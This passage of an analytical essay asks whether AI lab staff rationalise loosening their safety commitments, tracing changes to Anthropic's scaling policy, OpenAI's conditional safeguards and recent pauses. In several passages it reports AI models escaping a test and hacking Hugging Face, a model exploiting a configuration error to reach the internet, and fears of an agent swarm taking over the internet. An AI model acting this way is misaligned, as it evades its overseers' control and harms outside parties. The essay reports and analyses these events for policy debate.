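Moving between labs can strengthen the replacement argument. Someone who leaves OpenAI because she thinks it is careless now sees more risk in OpenAI leading, and so more benefit in helping a careful competitor beat it. Coxon made the same move two years after Leike and gave up on the second lab within months.

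People who leave a lab without criticising it are harder to find in the public record because few of them write about why they had no objection. VKTR reported in early 2026 that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur had left Anthropic to "start something new" and that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety there, had joined OpenAI. Scandinaro presumably considers work at a frontier lab acceptable, and apparently doesn't share the low opinion of OpenAI that Zarkesh encountered.

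If lab staff are right about their work, well-informed people who leave for unrelated reasons should still approve of it. These three departures support that only weakly. Scandinaro may feel loyal to a new employer, and wanting to start something new is little evidence of what a person thinks of the old job. The most useful testimony would come from someone who left to raise a family or teach, sold her shares, and still thought Anthropic made the world safer.

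### Few leave, and fewer speak

Public statements can give a badly distorted picture of what former employees think. Suppose 300 people leave a lab in a year, and 60 of them believe its work does harm. If six of those 60 publish critical essays and two of the other 240 publish defences of the lab, three-quarters of the published accounts will be critical, even though four-fifths of the people who left were not critics.

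The distortion can also run the other way. Former staff may keep quiet because they still own shares, hope to work in the industry again or don't want to hurt their friends. OpenAI's old exit agreements would also have kept many critics silent. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the published accounts can only show how self-justification might work in particular people, not how common it is at the labs.

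Former employees may also give up one of the labs' shared beliefs and keep another. Zarkesh wrote in his letter that he had changed his mind about Anthropic's effect on the world, but he still credited its warnings. Coxon still agreed with his former colleagues about the danger, so his leaving isn't independent evidence that they are right about it. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's warning of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and attributes it to the atmosphere inside the companies. But many researchers who have never worked at a frontier lab also take the risk seriously, and a belief can be true even if a company's atmosphere encourages it.

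These accounts are persuasive mainly because three people who knew Anthropic at different times describe much the same thing. Vendrov, writing about the company as it was three years ago, thinks its staff measure themselves against Altman. Zarkesh, who arrived later and worked on research, found that staff had an incentive to think badly of OpenAI. Coxon, who had come from OpenAI and knew the people there, thought the fear of it was sometimes excessive. The accounts aren't fully independent, because they appeared within three months of one another and the later writers could have read the earlier ones. The distrust may be partly deserved. But all three think the reasoning goes wrong when staff compare Anthropic with its rivals, and none suggests that staff underestimate the danger of AI.

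All these accounts also depend on memory, and people who have changed their minds easily misremember how sure they used to be. Documents written at the time would be better evidence. Sharma wrote two such documents while he was at Anthropic, one about planning for ambiguous and high-risk worlds and the other about strengthening the company's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He says he discussed the pressure on people's values in more detail in those documents and would like to share both, but his confidentiality agreements prevent it.

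## Have the labs' safety commitments moved as predicted?

Sharma can't share the documents he wrote at Anthropic, but the labs have published dated safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards that must be in place before a lab trains or releases a stronger model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

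A lab usually writes its safety commitments before it has a model dangerous enough to trigger them, so they restrict it little at first. If staff justify their work as they go, we would expect them to loosen the commitments at about the time these start to restrict their work, and to sincerely give safety as the reason. NASA came to accept damaged O-rings in roughly this way.

### What Anthropic changed

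In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

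That language is gone from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The main differences are these:

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training and release | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Rivals lack safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level and adds more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
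| Protecting models from theft by governments | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | Could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher | Could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Regular report on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had and loosened only what it would have to do later. The change to the research threshold fits the prediction best. Anthropic's models would have reached the old threshold next, and the company would then have had to make a case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept only the higher threshold, and it now only recommends that the industry make such a case.

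Anthropic's exception for careless rivals widened in stages. Williams and Freund trace it to the company's 2023 policy, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. By 2026 the exception had more or less become the general policy.

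In 2024, Anthropic also began testing its models thoroughly every six months instead of every three, because the shorter cycle had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of other work. It decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further tests but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, explaining that the level of ability it had first considered didn't require them. Each reason is plausible by itself, as NASA's usually were. But Anthropic also tightened the policy that year by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

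### The reasons Anthropic's staff gave

In the policy's new introduction, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The replacement argument had thus become the company's official reason for dropping a rule. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

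Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Both explanations can be true, but they involve different kinds of learning. Anthropic had learned which of its rules were clumsy. It had also learned that its rivals were fast, which affects both how much the company would lose by pausing and whether a pause would help.

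Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he took significant responsibility for the change and said he had been pushing for it. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But he admitted that people had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast", like Ulysses, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

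Some Anthropic employees apparently had the same impression. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward, he wrote, they almost always said that any such promise was vague, while the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

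This is one critic's memory, but it is unusually direct evidence of what staff relied on. If it is accurate, staff thought their work was acceptably safe partly because of the policy, and they should have become at least a little less sure when the company dropped the commitment. An employee who was as confident in March 2026 as in January, and now cited the collective action problem, would resemble the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos after Germany's surrender.

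### Learning or rationalising?

The best argument for the change is that the old policy encouraged motivated reasoning. A team that declared its model to be over a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so it had a reason to decide that the model was still under. Keeping the rule strict might have led staff to rationalize their reading of an ambiguous test result instead of rationalizing a change to the rule. Staff can more easily admit that a model is dangerous when the admission has smaller consequences.

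Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favorably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks, and they prefer the last option. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly thought that openly abandoning a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later.

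Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold, which would have dealt with the bias without removing the limit. That would have been a lot to ask, since, as Anthropic points out, no well-established organisations exist to do such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create them. They also think that a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that a published report concluding that the risk is too high won't have the same effect.

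The promises that remain in version 3.0 are narrow. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so that condition may almost never hold. Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a convincing case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, so a single competitor that cannot make that case frees Anthropic from this promise. Mowshowitz notes that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

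Anthropic did add some protection against its own bias. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it has to publish its reasoning, including how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Any outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. But the company doesn't have to use outside reviewers unless the model is among its most capable and it has removed important information from the public report.

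### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said that their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included a looser condition, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

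OpenAI's clause makes the most sense for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, blocking the same instructions in ChatGPT protects few people. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because another model that might escape adds to the risk of disaster however badly the rival behaves. A lab that had thought carefully about the reason for such a clause would probably limit it to misuse.

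Once several labs have such conditions, the most careless one can lower everyone's standards. Each lab can then accurately say it is responding to the others. Williams and Freund worried that other labs would treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return.

One of OpenAI's own limits came close to binding in August 2026. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting its safety framework. The timing fits the prediction. But OpenAI was also introducing monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs, and a company that only wanted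 to escape an inconvenient rule would be unlikely to do that. Settling the matter would take a comparison of what the old and new frameworks require of a model like Astra.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also paused some of its work after two of its models escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In early August it paused some testing of Astra, and on 18 August the company paused part of its training. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Ten days later the company started training its next, significantly more powerful model.

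The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company was resuming that training with stronger defences, such as keeping the models offline and using its strongest models to look for ways out.

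These pauses count against a strong version of the replacement argument, in which no lab can ever stop alone without losing too much. They are weaker evidence about how OpenAI would handle a doubtful case, because nobody can plausibly call it normal for a model to break into another company's computers. The same was true of the cracked fuel duct that made NASA ground the shuttle. The hack also made international news, so ignoring it would have been embarrassing whatever OpenAI's staff believed about safety.

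OpenAI's lobbying changed too. It asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). People who sincerely think they can't slow down alone should want rules for everyone. A national law might also suit OpenAI if it replaced stricter state laws, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI asked California to strengthen its own law.

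### Anthropic's six weeks

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of AI agents fanatically pursuing a goal. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and the evaluators had begun work there by November.

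Amodei went further in the second essay, writing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided they needed better alignment and security than the company then had. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes the passage. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and wrote that no safety incident had prompted it.

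Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a major training run, although no accident forced it to and apparently no rule required it. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the prediction, because if Anthropic's staff had changed the policy simply because they wanted to keep going, we would expect them to have continued without a delay.

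It is less clear how large a step this was. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because only the pretraining run stops, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

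Judging the six-week delay by how many days it sets back later models may be unfair to Anthropic, which wanted the time mainly to make its model better aligned and harder to steal. If the six weeks produce a safeguard that prevents a theft, it matters little that later models are hardly delayed. But if those models arrive only a few days late, Anthropic also gave up less than six weeks of its lead, though it might still lose sales by releasing the next model later.

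Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The price had been swinging by more than that for reasons unrelated to safety, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay had no financial cost. But employees with shares had no obvious loss to weigh against the delay.

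Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's model predicts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because both estimates come from that group's work, their rough agreement is not independent support.

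In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock find that even the 60-day version would gain about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow down to 85. The comparison is fair if Anthropic thinks it has done enough. But Amodei called the wait a first small step, and a company that believes it faces a collective action problem would do less alone than it asks of everyone together. A company that merely wanted to look careful would also call its wait a first step.

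Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but this is a much weaker safeguard than the old policy. People set limits in advance because they expect their later judgement to be under pressure, and this promise relies on that later judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

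### Evidence that would decide

It is reasonable to judge each revision on its merits, as someone argued in a LessWrong discussion of the new policy, and not to assume that a looser rule is worse. But the direction of the whole series is also evidence. If a lab honestly revising its rules from experience were equally likely to loosen or tighten them, four loosenings in a row would happen one time in 16. If the first rules were so strict that honest revisions would loosen them 80% of the time, four in a row would happen about 41% of the time.

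Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules that could stop it from building a model and added rules about testing, explaining and reporting. We would expect this if its staff were protecting their work, but also if they had correctly concluded that stopping while others continue does no good. An outsider could learn more by listing every change in each version up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and asking people who don't know which company made the changes whether each one was an improvement.

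The dates of internal proposals would also help show why Karnofsky's colleagues came to support dropping the pause. Experience is the likelier cause if they changed their minds when no model was near a threshold, but the threshold probably influenced them if they did so in the weeks when test results were getting close to it. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could check this if Anthropic let them read old documents as well as current ones.

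The collective action argument also implies that Anthropic should be willing to restore a firm promise to pause if OpenAI and Google adopt strict safety rules and let outsiders check them. OpenAI described one such rule on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. If both companies adopt such rules and Anthropic finds that some other competitor still makes the promise impossible, it may be right, but the argument will no longer be about the original rivals.

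An earlier test comes in January, when Anthropic plans to start the training run it delayed by "at least" six weeks. Amodei wrote that the run needed a higher standard of alignment and security. The learning account will look much more plausible if the company publishes that standard and shows that it has met it, or if it waits longer because it hasn't met the standard, even after a competitor releases a stronger model. If training begins on schedule and outsiders can't tell what changed, the delay will be hard to distinguish from an ordinary gap between models.
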